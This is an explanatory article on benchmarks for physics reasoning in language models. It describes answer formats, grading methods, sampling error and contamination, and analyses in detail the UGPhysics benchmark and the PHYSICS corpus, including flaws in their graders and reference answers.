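# Benchmarks for physics reasoning in large language models

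## What a physics benchmark measures and how its answers are graded

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics problems with reference answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most test large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text, such as answers to written questions. Others test vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. The problems range from school exercises to questions that specialists based on their own research. A smaller group of benchmarks uses no equations and tests intuitive physics, the everyday understanding of how objects fall, collide and pass behind one another.

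Physics benchmarks measure only part of skill in physics. Nearly all of them pose problems with definite answers and score a model by the share it answers correctly. They don't test whether a model can choose a question worth asking or build an apparatus to answer it.

### From a problem to a score

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a statics exercise among its 500 problems. Three identical balls lie on a smooth surface, touching one another, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

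The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball along a line whose angle to the vertical has cosine √6/3. Three such forces N support the top ball's weight P, so 3N × √6/3 = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part of N, which is N/√3 = P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outwards. The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with two forces of size T at 60° to each other, which add up to √3 T. Setting √3 T equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6), about 0.136P.

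Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave this problem to GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, which answered P/(3√6). The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is √6 P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 shows that the two are equal, but the benchmark's grader, a program that compares formulas, gave the response zero. A grader is whatever decides if a response matches the reference answer, and it can be a program, another language model or a person.

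### Answer formats

The answer to the rope problem is a formula. Other benchmark problems require a letter, a number, an equation, several answers at once or a full written solution, and the answer format limits what a grader can find out.

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade, since the grader only compares one letter with another. With four options, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, as it would on the 10,002 questions about images and video that Chow, Mao and colleagues collected in *PhysBench* (2025). Qiu and colleagues object that a model can also find the right option by elimination or pattern matching, without the reasoning the question is meant to test. Guessing scores 50% when the task is to tell a possible event from an impossible one, as in the videos that Bordes, Garrido and colleagues made for *IntPhys 2* (2025). Some video models don't produce text answers,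 so researchers compute from the model's output how "surprising" each frame was and expect the impossible video to score higher. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), for example, applies this method to IntPhys 2.

When a question asks for a number with a unit, the model has no options to choose from and is much less likely to guess correctly. The grader accepts any answer within a tolerance, which is 1% in both *UGPhysics* (2025), a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, and *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of PhD-exam problems. If each ball in the rope problem weighed 10 newtons, the correct tension would be about 1.36 newtons, and such a grader would accept anything between about 1.35 and 1.37. But a single number checks a formula for only one set of values. A response that reaches 1.36 newtons by wrong reasoning earns full credit,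 and one with the right physics but a slip in the last multiplication earns nothing.

A symbolic expression gives the answer for every value of the weight, so a wrong factor or exponent is visible in the answer. Qiu and colleagues accept only a single symbolic expression, in any equivalent form, and don't allow decimals or equations. The grader must then recognise equivalent forms. This is harder with equations, because 3√6 T = P and T/P = √6/18 are equivalent, and multiplying both sides by any non-zero factor gives another equivalent equation.

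Many examination questions have several parts. One problem in PRISM-Physics, a benchmark of advanced problems, asks for a diver's speed at impact and time of fall, the equation of motion under water and its solution, an estimate of the depth at which the speed has dropped to a tenth, and the depth as a function of time. Separate answers let a grader see where a solution failed, but someone has to choose how to combine their scores. Zhao and colleagues count a problem as solved only if every answer is right, and their 1,034 problems have 2,559 answers. Under this rule, a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of four answers right solves the whole problem only 66% of the time. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer, the whole problem also counts as unsolved. GPT-5.6-Sol matched the reference on all four parts of the diver problem, with trivial differences such as (bV₀/m)t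 for bV₀t/m, but PRISM-Physics's rule-based grader scored the response as wrong.

A full worked solution is the closest to what a human examiner sees. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HiPhO*, collected thirteen physics olympiad papers and graded both the final answer and the steps, taking whichever gave more marks. They had official marking schemes for seven of the papers. Marking the steps gives credit for partly correct work that would be missed by checking only the final answer, but it also ties that credit to one way of solving the problem. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a Google model on the theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad, with all grading done by hand. The model's solutions sometimes skipped a minor step that carried marks even though they were essentially correct. On one part, the official scheme gives 0.1 points each for the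 behaviour of a velocity at very large and very small radius, which a solver who takes another route has no reason to write down.

### Kinds of grader

A rule-based grader is fixed code that matches multiple-choice letters, checks numbers against a tolerance, and uses computer algebra, such as the Python library SymPy, to test whether two formulas are equal. It is fast and gives the same verdict every time. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the response and the reference answer and returns a verdict, usually following written instructions. It does not need to solve the problem itself. Many benchmarks run the code first, then use the judge to recheck the answers the code rejected.

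Physics answers are usually harder to grade than arithmetic answers because a correct answer can be written in several ways. The simplest difference is in units, since 0.055 s and 55 ms are the same answer. Rounding is harder to handle, because a reference may keep a logarithm that the model has evaluated numerically. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer works out to −10⁹α/(2ω ln 3) and the model's answer is −4.557 × 10⁸ α/ω. The two agree to within 0.2% but are not algebraically equal. Physicists also drop constants by convention, so the spin of an electron is ħ/2 in one book and 1/2 in another. A problem may also define two names for one quantity. If it states that hν = E₂ − E₁, then χ₀hν/kT and χ₀(E₂ − E₁)/kT are both correct, but code that compares only the two formulas cannot detect that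 they are equivalent. These difficulties also affected OlympiadBench, an earlier competition benchmark. *UGPhysics* reports a 12% rate of wrong verdicts on its physics problems.

An LLM judge handles differences in convention better than rule-based code does, but it is less reliable with numbers. *UGPhysics* reports that judges often go wrong on numerical values, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that judges tend to accept wrong answers when they come from stronger models. Graders that combine the two methods accept an answer if either the code or the judge accepts it. This recovers correct answers that the code rejected, but it keeps the code's false acceptances and adds the judge's. The gain can still be large. On a test set of graded answers, Zheng and colleagues found that their rule-based grader was right 38.62% of the time and their best combination 95.92%. However, they built that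 set largely from correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, which code handles worst, so the gap on ordinary responses is probably smaller.

### Repeated attempts and sampling error

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often ask it several times. Two common scores summarize the results. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts at each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its expected mean@4 is 60%. Its expected pass@4 is about 97%, because the chance of four failures is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

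The gap between mean@k and pass@k reflects how consistent a model is across attempts. A model that always solves six problems in ten and never solves the other four would score 60% on both measures. On the original version of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, Ansari and colleagues measured a mean@4 of 61.0% and a pass@4 of 72.0% for GPT-5.6-Sol. If each attempt at every problem had an independent 61% chance of success, pass@4 would have been near 98%, so on most problems the model either succeeded consistently or failed consistently. Pass@k overstates a model's ability when nobody can tell which of its attempts is right. It is nearly useless for multiple choice, since guessing among four options gives a pass@4 of 68%.

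A score also carries sampling error, because the problems are a sample of all those the benchmark might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for right-or-wrong scoring as

√(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of problems. A score of 87% on 50 problems has a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13/50), which is 0.048, or nearly 5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way and runs from about 78% to 96%. Two models a few points apart on such a set may be equally good. The same 87% on 5,520 problems would have a standard error of less than half a point.

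Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a benchmark score only up to a limit. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, four attempts per question halve the variance, and no number of attempts removes more than two thirds of it. When several questions share a passage or a set-up, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so they give less information than the same number of independent questions. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. On one reading test, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated this way. The same mistake is easy to make with physics benchmarks that split a long problem into parts or count a translation as a new problem.

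### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. The model's score may then reflect memory. Textbook exercises are an obvious risk because copies circulate online.

The usual check for whether a model was trained on a benchmark's problems is the 5-gram test, from *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A 5-gram is a run of five tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The tester joins a problem and its answer into one text, picks five random starting points, gives the model everything up to each point, and compares the next five tokens it produces with the real ones. If most of the runs match exactly, the model was probably trained on the text. The small model Qwen-1.8B reproduced all five runs for 25 problems in the test portion of MATH, a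 set of competition mathematics problems. Because some text is easy to guess, Xu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the benchmark and measured how far accuracy fell on the new wording.

Both *UGPhysics* and Zheng and colleagues apply the simple form of the test to a handful of models. A clean result is reassuring about those models but is little evidence about others. The exact-match version misses problems that entered training in paraphrase or translation, and developers seldom publish their training data. A benchmark that was clean at release can also enter the training set of any later model. Other defences have drawbacks too. Qiu and colleagues chose problems that a direct web search does not easily find and released solutions for only 100 of the 500. Yu and colleagues used olympiad papers from 2024 and 2025, which were new at the time, but that protection weakens each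 year. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, keeps its reference answers private, so outsiders cannot check them for mistakes without solving the problems again.

### The benchmarks and their names

Several of these benchmarks have confusingly similar names. Two unrelated works are called PHYSICS. One, by Zheng and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere, is mostly training data, and this report calls it "the PHYSICS corpus". The other, by Zhao and colleagues at Yale and elsewhere, consists of problems from PhD qualifying exams. PhysBench is a set of questions about images and video. PHYBench is the set of text problems with symbolic answers that includes the example with the balls and the rope. *PhyBench* (Meng, Shao and colleagues, 2024), whose name differs from PHYBench only in capitalization, tests image generators. It has 700 prompts across 31 physical scenarios,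 such as an elephant and a mouse on a seesaw, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score whether the resulting picture obeys physics.

The table starts with three older tests that contain some physics: MMLU (an exam covering many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and OlympiadBench. The counts for these three include only text problems in physics. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions across many fields.

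| Benchmark | Level | Size | Answer format | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (physics) | High school, undergraduate | 548 | Multiple choice | Rule-based |
| GPQA (physics) | Graduate | 227 | Multiple choice | Rule-based |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | Competition | 376 | Four types of short answer | Rule-based |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate | 5,520, in English and Chinese | Seven types, including lists of answers | Rules, then LLM judge |
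| PHYSICS corpus | High school to graduate | 8,284, in English and Chinese | Seven types | Rules, then LLM judge |
| PHYBench | High school to olympiad | 500 | One symbolic expression | Rule-based |
| HiPhO | Olympiad | 360 problems from 13 papers | Six types, with worked solutions | Rules and LLM judge, with step marks |
| PHYSICS (PhD exams) | PhD qualifying exam | 1,034 | Several numbers, formulas or short texts per problem | LLM judge |
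| PRISM-Physics | Advanced | 1,401 | Final answers and derivations | Rule-based |
| HLE-Physics | Expert | 230 | Multiple choice or short answer | LLM judge |
| CMT-Benchmark | Research | 50 | Numbers, choices, algebraic and operator expressions | Automatic code |
| CritPt | Research | 70 challenges, with smaller checkpoints | Final answers | Automatic, with private answers |
| PhysBench | Everyday scenes | 10,002 | Four-option multiple choice on images and video | Match with the correct option |
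| IntPhys 2 | Everyday scenes | Videos on four principles | Possible or impossible | Match, or a surprise score |

### The claim that models struggle

Benchmark papers from 2025 report much the same finding, that frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, are weak at physics that takes more than recall. *UGPhysics* says that current models "still struggle with complex physics reasoning", despite strong results in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on their corpus. Qiu and colleagues reported that the best model scored 36.9% on PHYBench, against 61.9% for physics students at Peking University. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a "striking gap" between models and the demands of research.

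Ansari and colleagues questioned the claim because physicists who use these models in their own work report strong abilities that the scores do not reflect. A low score can have several causes. In a model error, the problem is well posed and the reference answer is correct, but the response is wrong. In a grader error, the grader misjudges the response, as it did with the rope. In a benchmark error, the problem or its reference answer is defective. For example, one item in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to fly from emission to detection, with 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds as the options, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol responded that the problem did not give enough information to determine the answer. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds, so the response counted as a failure in physics.

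## UGPhysics: undergraduate exercises in text

UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, from the motion of a particle to quantum mechanics and semiconductors. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, three universities in mainland China and the chip maker NVIDIA built it from exercise books and presented their paper, *UGPhysics*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The best model they tested solved half of the problems. *ABench-Physics* (2025), which introduces another set of difficult problems, cites UGPhysics and the PHYSICS corpus as finding "significant limitations" in even the best models.

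### From exercise books to test problems

The team used Mathpix, a program that recognizes printed text and formulas, to convert PDF files of several undergraduate exercise books into LaTeX, the typesetting code physicists use for equations. They corrected the output by hand and divided each exercise into a problem, a worked solution and a final answer. To find duplicates, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

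UGPhysics leaves out every exercise with an image, to test reasoning from text alone. It also leaves out estimates, proofs and explanations, which have no single definite answer. One discarded question asks for the best estimate of the cosmic ray flux at sea level. Another asks how electrode polarization affects the dielectric constant of water at high and low frequencies. A physics course needs questions like these, but a program can't grade them against a reference answer, so a UGPhysics score doesn't measure rough estimation or written argument.

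Many of the exercises have several steps, each using the previous result. The team split these into separate problems and wrote the necessary information into each. An early mistake therefore doesn't invalidate the later answers, as it would under the all-or-nothing rule that Zhao and colleagues use for PhD-exam questions. However, several problems may now share one set-up, so Miller's warning about related questions applies. Splitting also fails if the editor omits a needed fact from an earlier step.

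UGPhysics contains 5,520 problems in Chinese, which the team translated into English. Problems average about 82 tokens and their worked solutions about 319. The 13 subjects vary widely in size. Quantum mechanics has 1,019 problems in each language, atomic physics (which here includes nuclear and particle physics) has 915, and classical mechanics has 836, while geometrical optics has only 58.

Each answer has one of seven types: a number, an expression such as √(2/μσω), an equation, an interval, true or false, a multiple-choice letter, or a list of answers of these types. The prompt specifies which type the model should give, and the grader uses the type to choose a grading rule.

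The team also had GPT-4o label each problem with the main skill it requires. It labelled 2,220 problems as math derivation (working out a new relation from known ones), 1,957 as laws application (choosing and using a law such as Coulomb's), 584 as knowledge recall (remembering definitions and basic facts) and 553 as practical application (modelling a concrete situation and calculating a result). The other 206 fitted none of the four. The boundaries between the skills are loose, since the labelling prompt's example of practical application, finding a car's final velocity with the work-energy theorem, could as easily count as laws application. The team reports no human check of the labels.

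### How MARJ grades an answer

The team named its grader MARJ, for Model-Assistant Rule-based Judgment. It works in this order:

1. The prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box, without the unit. If there are several answers, the model lists them in the box with commas between them.
2. The code counts the answers. If the number differs from the number in the reference, MARJ rejects the response at once and GPT-4o plays no part.
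3. The code compares each answer with its reference. It converts true-or-false and multiple-choice answers to a standard form, compares numbers within a tolerance, and compares intervals by their two endpoints. For expressions and equations, it tests whether the two are equal, either as written or after it has removed the physical constants from both.
4. If the answers match, MARJ accepts the response, again without GPT-4o.
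5. If any answer fails, the code sends GPT-4o the problem, the reference solution and answers, and the model's own solution and answers. GPT-4o judges all the answers together, with instructions to watch for missing constants and for quantities that the problem defines in two ways. Its verdict is final.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix resets its success flag before checking each answer and reads the flag only after the last, so a list with a wrong first answer and a right last one would pass. This contradicts the main text, which says that the rules reject a response if any answer is wrong. The error may exist only in the printed version.

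The text and the pseudocode also share a flaw in how they compare numbers. The code writes each number in scientific notation, as a leading factor times a power of ten, and checks only that the leading factors agree to within 1%. The pseudocode computes the exponents but never uses them. A model that answers 3.0 × 10³ when the reference is 3.0 × 10⁶ is therefore marked correct, and the mistake is never caught because GPT-4o rechecks only rejected answers.

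The rule compares leading factors because the box holds no unit, so 0.055 (in seconds) and 55 (in milliseconds) are both correct. The team gives another example in which the reference is 3000 and the model answers 3.02 × 10⁶, having used a different unit and rounded along the way. But the code cannot distinguish a missing factor of a thousand from a switch between metres and millimetres. The rule can also reject good answers near a power of ten. If the reference is 10.0 and the model answers 9.98, the leading factors are 1.00 and 9.98, so the code rejects an answer that is only 0.2% off, and GPT-4o has to correct the mistake.

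How much this inflates the scores depends on which mistakes models make. A wrong number unrelated to the reference would rarely be accepted, since the chance of agreement within 1% is about 0.9% if leading digits are spread as they usually are in physical data. The rule mostly helps models that set the problem up correctly and then lose a power of ten, for example by mixing centimetres with metres. A human examiner would probably give such a solution most of its marks, though not on a test that scores only the final answer.

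Removing the constants causes a similar problem for formulas. The team's list has 25 entries, including the speed of light c, the Planck constant h and the Boltzmann constant k. Removing them lets the code accept both ħ/2 and 1/2 for the spin of an electron. However, it also reduces both the energy of a photon, hc/λ, and its momentum, h/λ, to 1/λ, so the rule as described would accept the momentum as the answer to a question about the energy. The letter k also usually stands for the stiffness of a spring, so if the code removes constants by symbol, it would treat mg/k and mg as equal.

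The team tested MARJ on 100 randomly chosen responses that people had already judged against the reference answers, and MARJ gave the same verdict on 98. This 2% error rate is far below the 12% the team quotes for OlympiadBench, but the sample is small. The agreement rate has a Wilson interval of about 93% to 99%, used here because the simple standard-error formula breaks down so close to 100%. A flaw that affected 1% of responses would be missing from a sample of this size 37% of the time. The test also assumed that the reference answers were correct, so it could not detect wrong ones.

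In 2026, Ansari and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a newer judge and then had physicists review 22 answers that the grader rejected. Three were correct answers to sound questions. The physicists did not review accepted answers, so nobody has yet measured how often the power-of-ten rule accepts a wrong answer.

### The 2025 results

*UGPhysics* tested 31 models. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and the other 28 were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. Of the open-weight models, 14 were general chat models, eight were specialised in mathematics, and six were reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The paper tested no models from Google or Anthropic, and the strongest OpenAI model it tested was o1-mini, the small version of the company's first reasoning model. An appendix lists o1-preview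 instead of o1-mini, but every table of results names o1-mini.

o1-mini came first with 49.8%, averaged over the two languages. Only one other model passed 40%, and 15 of the 31 scored below 20%. Most of those 15 were small, with between 6 and 16 billion parameters. Size made a large difference within a family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model from Meta that learned to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 13.1% with 8 billion parameters and 40.2% with 70 billion.

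The table lists the eight highest-scoring models, ordered by their average over both languages, with their results on the two skills where they scored lowest. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | All problems, English | All problems, Chinese | Derivation, English | Derivation, Chinese | Practical application, English | Practical application, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
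| o1-mini | 50.0 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46.0 | 34.4 | 38.6 | 31.4 | 43.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 39.6 | 39.4 | 33.7 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 38.0 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 37.4 | 37.3 | 28.2 | 31.9 | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.0 | 36.5 | 29.0 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
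| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.1 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 22.1 | 37.3 | 22.2 |

The team contrasted these scores with mathematics, where o1-mini solved over 90% of the MATH competition set and over 60% of harder olympiad and undergraduate problems. They concluded that physics requires more than mathematical skill, citing the small gains from extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat the general Qwen2.5 by only 0.14 points at 7 billion parameters and 3.3 points at 72 billion, whereas such training usually adds around ten points or more in mathematics.

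The full results are less favourable to mathematics training than the team's summary, which describes minor improvements. OpenMath2-Llama-3.1, which NVIDIA trained on 2.3 million examples derived from two mathematics benchmarks, scored below the ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model at both sizes (9.1% against 12.5% for the small version, and 21.3% against 27.7% for the large one). Where mathematics training did help, it helped most on mathematical derivation problems. The larger Qwen2.5-Math gained about five points on these over its general counterpart, but only about one on practical application.

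The team reports that derivation was the weakest skill, and in English this holds for all eight models in the table. In Chinese it holds only for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, both by less than a point, while the other six did worst on practical application. Mistral Large scored 37.4% on practical problems in English and 27.1% in Chinese, but did slightly better on derivations in Chinese. This may be because derivations consist largely of formulas, which are the same in both languages, while practical problems describe situations in words. All eight models did best on recall, where o1-mini reached 69.2% in English. Recall questions may also be easier to grade, since a definition or a unit has fewer equivalent forms than a derived formula.

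The team also described differences between subjects as relatively small, and reported that eight strong models averaged 27.0% in semiconductor physics, the best subject, and 13.8% in theoretical mechanics. These averages can't be right for those models, because the detailed tables show all eight scoring between 37% and 64% in semiconductor physics. The differences are not small either. In English, o1-mini solved 64% of the semiconductor problems but only 28% of those in geometrical optics. The geometrical optics score is 16 problems out of 58, so its standard error is about six points, but most of the other strong models were also weak in that subject. Geometrical optics relies heavily on ray diagrams, so the exercises that can be posed without a picture may not be typical.

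Some models scored much lower in Chinese than in English, while others barely changed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost almost 12 points in Chinese and Llama 3.3 lost ten, but o1-mini and the general Qwen models in the same size range stayed within about half a point. UGPhysics attributes the difference to training data, since Llama models saw little Chinese text and Qwen models saw much more. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from a Qwen model and still lost more than eight points. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 may have tied the distilled models' reasoning more closely to English. Bad translation is an unlikely cause, because the problems were originally in Chinese and any loss of meaning should have lowered the English scores instead.

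Contamination probably had little effect on these results, because the 5-gram test flagged fewer than 1% of problems for each of the eight open-weight models it covered. The test did not cover o1-mini.

### The output limit

*UGPhysics* let o1-mini and the open-weight reasoning models generate up to 8,192 tokens, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives a limit of 4,096, but this applied to the ordinary chat and mathematics models, some of which had a still lower limit because of how their developers trained them. A limit of 4,096 would have seriously handicapped the reasoning models, which can use thousands of tokens before they reach an answer.

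Even the higher limit may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. The team notes that a model that exceeds it can return no output. Such a response has no boxed answer, so MARJ would reject it at the counting step without consulting GPT-4o. The team doesn't report how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI allowed only temperature 1 for o1-mini, so its answers varied at random from run to run. The other models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. Over 5,520 problems in each language, the random variation would have changed o1-mini's total score very little.

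### A hundred wrong answers from o1-mini

UGPhysics had people classify 100 of o1-mini's incorrect answers by cause. The main causes they recorded were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied laws. In mathematics, by contrast, calculation slips are a major source of error. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because MARJ accepts answers with the wrong power of ten, so slips of that kind would not have entered the sample.

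The paper prints three of the wrong answers in full. In one clear failure, o1-mini was asked to find the current in a rotating metal disc. The disc has conductivity σ and thickness t and turns at angular velocity ω, and a magnetic field B passes through a patch of area a² at distance r from the axis. The patch moves at speed ωr, so the voltage across it is ωrBa. Its resistance is a/(σat), or 1/(σt), so the current is σtωrBa if the rest of the disc adds no resistance. o1-mini instead integrated from the centre of the disc out to radius a, as if the field covered the middle. It obtained a formula containing a³, then replaced it with πσωBta² without a derivation, citing "simplifying constants".

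The example of missing knowledge is harder to judge. It asks for the mass of a hole (a missing electron that behaves like a positive particle) in the semiconductor indium phosphide, given a dielectric constant of 9.6 and two energies, E_g = 1.400 eV and E_C = 1.386 eV. The solution takes the difference, 0.014 eV, as the energy that binds an electron to a hole, which gives 0.095 electron masses. o1-mini assumed 0.01 eV instead and got 0.07. It should have used the data, but the problem doesn't identify E_C as the energy of an absorption line, and physicists normally use that symbol for the edge of the conduction band. The solution refers to "these absorption lines" as though they had already been introduced, so the team seems to have dropped the explanation when it split a longer exercise.

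In the third example, which the annotators classed as flawed reasoning, the reference answer is wrong. A crystal has N atoms in N normal positions, and N′ gaps between them where an atom can lodge. Moving an atom into a gap costs energy w. The question is how many atoms, n, will most probably be in the gaps at temperature T, with n, N and N′ all much greater than 1. There are C(N, n) ways to choose which atoms leave and C(N′, n) ways to choose which gaps they fill, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n things out of N. The most probable n makes the logarithm of the product of these, minus nw/kT, as large as possible. This leads to

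n² / ((N − n)(N′ − n)) = e^(−w/kT).

When n is small compared with N and N′, the solution is n = √(NN′) e^(−w/2kT), which is the usual textbook result and was o1-mini's answer. The reference answer, e^(−w/kT), is always less than 1, so it can't be a number of atoms much greater than 1. It is the right-hand side of the exact equation, and someone apparently lost the left-hand side while extracting the answer. The annotators replaced C(N, n) with C(N, N − n) as a correction, but the two are equal, since choosing which atoms leave also fixes which ones stay. They did not mark a real mistake in o1-mini's working, a stray −2 that comes from a careless approximation and then disappears without explanation.

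The three printed examples are not a random sample of the hundred, but the annotators evidently assumed that the reference was correct and looked for a fault in the response. Some of the errors they attributed to o1-mini may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

### The score since 2025

Newer models score far higher than o1-mini did. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported average scores of 78.25% for Claude Fable 5, 83.00% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 86.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a random sample of 100 of the English problems, before removing any faulty questions.

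## The PHYSICS corpus: textbook problems for training and testing

Zheng and colleagues built the PHYSICS corpus for both training and testing models, whereas UGPhysics is only for testing. The corpus has 14,568 training items and 2,000 test items. The team presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, arguing that models lagged in physics partly because good training data was scarce. The corpus is unrelated to the PhD-exam benchmark of the same name.

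### From textbooks to 16,568 items

The problems come from more than 100 textbooks and exercise books. The team converted the PDF files to text with recognition software. GPT-4o then extracted questions, answers or question-answer pairs from each book, one segment at a time. To catch hallucinations, the team compared each pair with the original passage in the book. Where a book printed questions and answers separately, they matched them by chapter and problem number.

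GPT-4o also corrected recognition errors, such as a 3 that the software had read as a 5. The team dropped problems that needed a figure or the surrounding text, and human experts removed wrong answers and mismatched pairs. This left 8,284 problems, some in Chinese and some in English. GPT-4o translated each into the other language, which doubled the total to 16,568. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the translations, and more than five experts corrected them by hand.

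The team keeps the Chinese and English versions of each problem together in either the training set or the test set, so that a model doesn't train on a question in one language and get tested on it in the other. The team also removed problems that overlapped with existing public datasets. They don't report a search for near-duplicates within the corpus, although a hundred physics textbooks are likely to share many classic exercises.

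The 2,000 test items are evenly divided among mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, optics and modern physics. They are divided much less evenly among the four difficulty levels, although the team describes these as balanced: 48 are high-school items, 196 are at the level of high-school olympiads, 418 are from undergraduate courses for students of other subjects, and 1,338 are from courses for physics students. Since each problem appears in two languages, the high-school score is based on about 24 different problems.

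The corpus uses nearly the same answer types as UGPhysics, but also allows open-ended answers. Some items are poorly suited to grading. One describes how Ramsauer and Townsend found in the 1920s that slow electrons pass through argon almost unhindered, and asks for the origin of the effect. The reference answer, which the corpus labels as numerical, is δ₀ = π, where δ₀ is the phase shift of one component of the electron's wave. A response could explain the effect correctly in words without giving that equation.

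Zheng and colleagues consider their data much better than that of UGPhysics. From a set of 2,000 UGPhysics items, they reviewed by hand the 789 that none of six models had solved. They judged only 19% of these valid, with flawed questions in 53% and flawed answers in 28%. That would make about 636 of the 2,000 items defective, and a model could hardly score above 68%. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro later averaged 86.5% on a random sample of the English problems, including faulty ones. The reviewers probably counted many answerable questions as flawed, since one of their categories covers conditions that textbooks usually leave unstated. They report no similar review of the items that models failed in their own corpus.

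### Grading 600 nm against 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m

The grader follows the same order as MARJ, the grader of UGPhysics, but a small specialised model takes the place of GPT-4o:

1. The code compares the response with the reference, using the open-source library Math-Verify and a list of unit conversions. If they match, the response is correct.
2. If they don't, a model called physics-xVerify reads the question, the response and the reference and gives a verdict. A response fails only if both the code and the model reject it.

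One of the team's examples asks for the wavelength of light that passes through a slit 0.2 mm wide. The first dark fringe lies 4.5 mm from the centre of a screen 1.5 m away. The wavelength is the slit width times the fringe distance, divided by the distance to the screen:

λ = (0.2 × 10⁻³ × 4.5 × 10⁻³)/1.5 = 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m.

If the correct answer is 0.0000006 m and a model answers 600 nm, code that ignores units compares 600 with 0.0000006 and wrongly rejects the answer. Code that converts nanometres to metres (1 nm = 10⁻⁹ m) gets 600 × 10⁻⁹ m, which matches the correct answer.

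However, the prompt instructs models to leave the unit out of the final-answer box. A model that does so writes only 600, so the code has no unit to convert. Physics-xVerify must then judge whether a number that differs from the reference by a factor of a billion is correct. The team used GPT-4o to write the training examples for Physics-xVerify, with instructions that list 600 and 0.6, both without units, as correct forms of this answer. Physics-xVerify therefore learns to accept answers that are off by powers of ten, much as MARJ does by ignoring exponents, and may also accept a response that is actually wrong by a factor of a thousand.

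The team made physics-xVerify by further training of xVerify, an existing model with 8 billion parameters that judges answers. They used only 918 pairs of a reference answer and a candidate answer, about half of them from physics and the rest from mathematics. Then they compared several graders on a separate set of 2,238 pairs, which GPT-4o had also written and people had checked:

| Grader | Accuracy (%) | Time |
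|---|---|---|
| Rules from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 34.20 | 1 min 29 s |
| The team's rules | 38.62 | 1 min 46 s |
| The team's rules, then GPT-4o | 58.58 | 20 min 25 s |
| The team's rules, then Omni-Judge | 67.39 | 7 min 14 s |
| The team's rules, then xVerify | 83.34 | 4 min 28 s |
| The team's rules, then physics-xVerify | 95.92 | 4 min 37 s |

### The wrong answers in the grader's test

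A combined grader accepts every wrong answer that either of its parts accepts, so the test needs the kinds of wrong answers that models actually give. Of the test's 2,238 pairs, 1,066 contain wrong answers, and the team reports that the grader accepted only one of them. That answer gave a current, "1.5 A", as the thickness of an absorbing layer, when the correct value was 2.1661 cm.

Most of the wrong answers were probably easy to reject. The team instructed GPT-4o to make them completely wrong in both value and unit, and the examples for the wavelength problem include 12 kg, 0.3 J and 45 s. Models that fail a physics problem more often get a factor of 2, a sign or a power of ten wrong. The test shows that the grader rejects answers in the wrong units, but it gives little evidence that the grader catches these more plausible mistakes.

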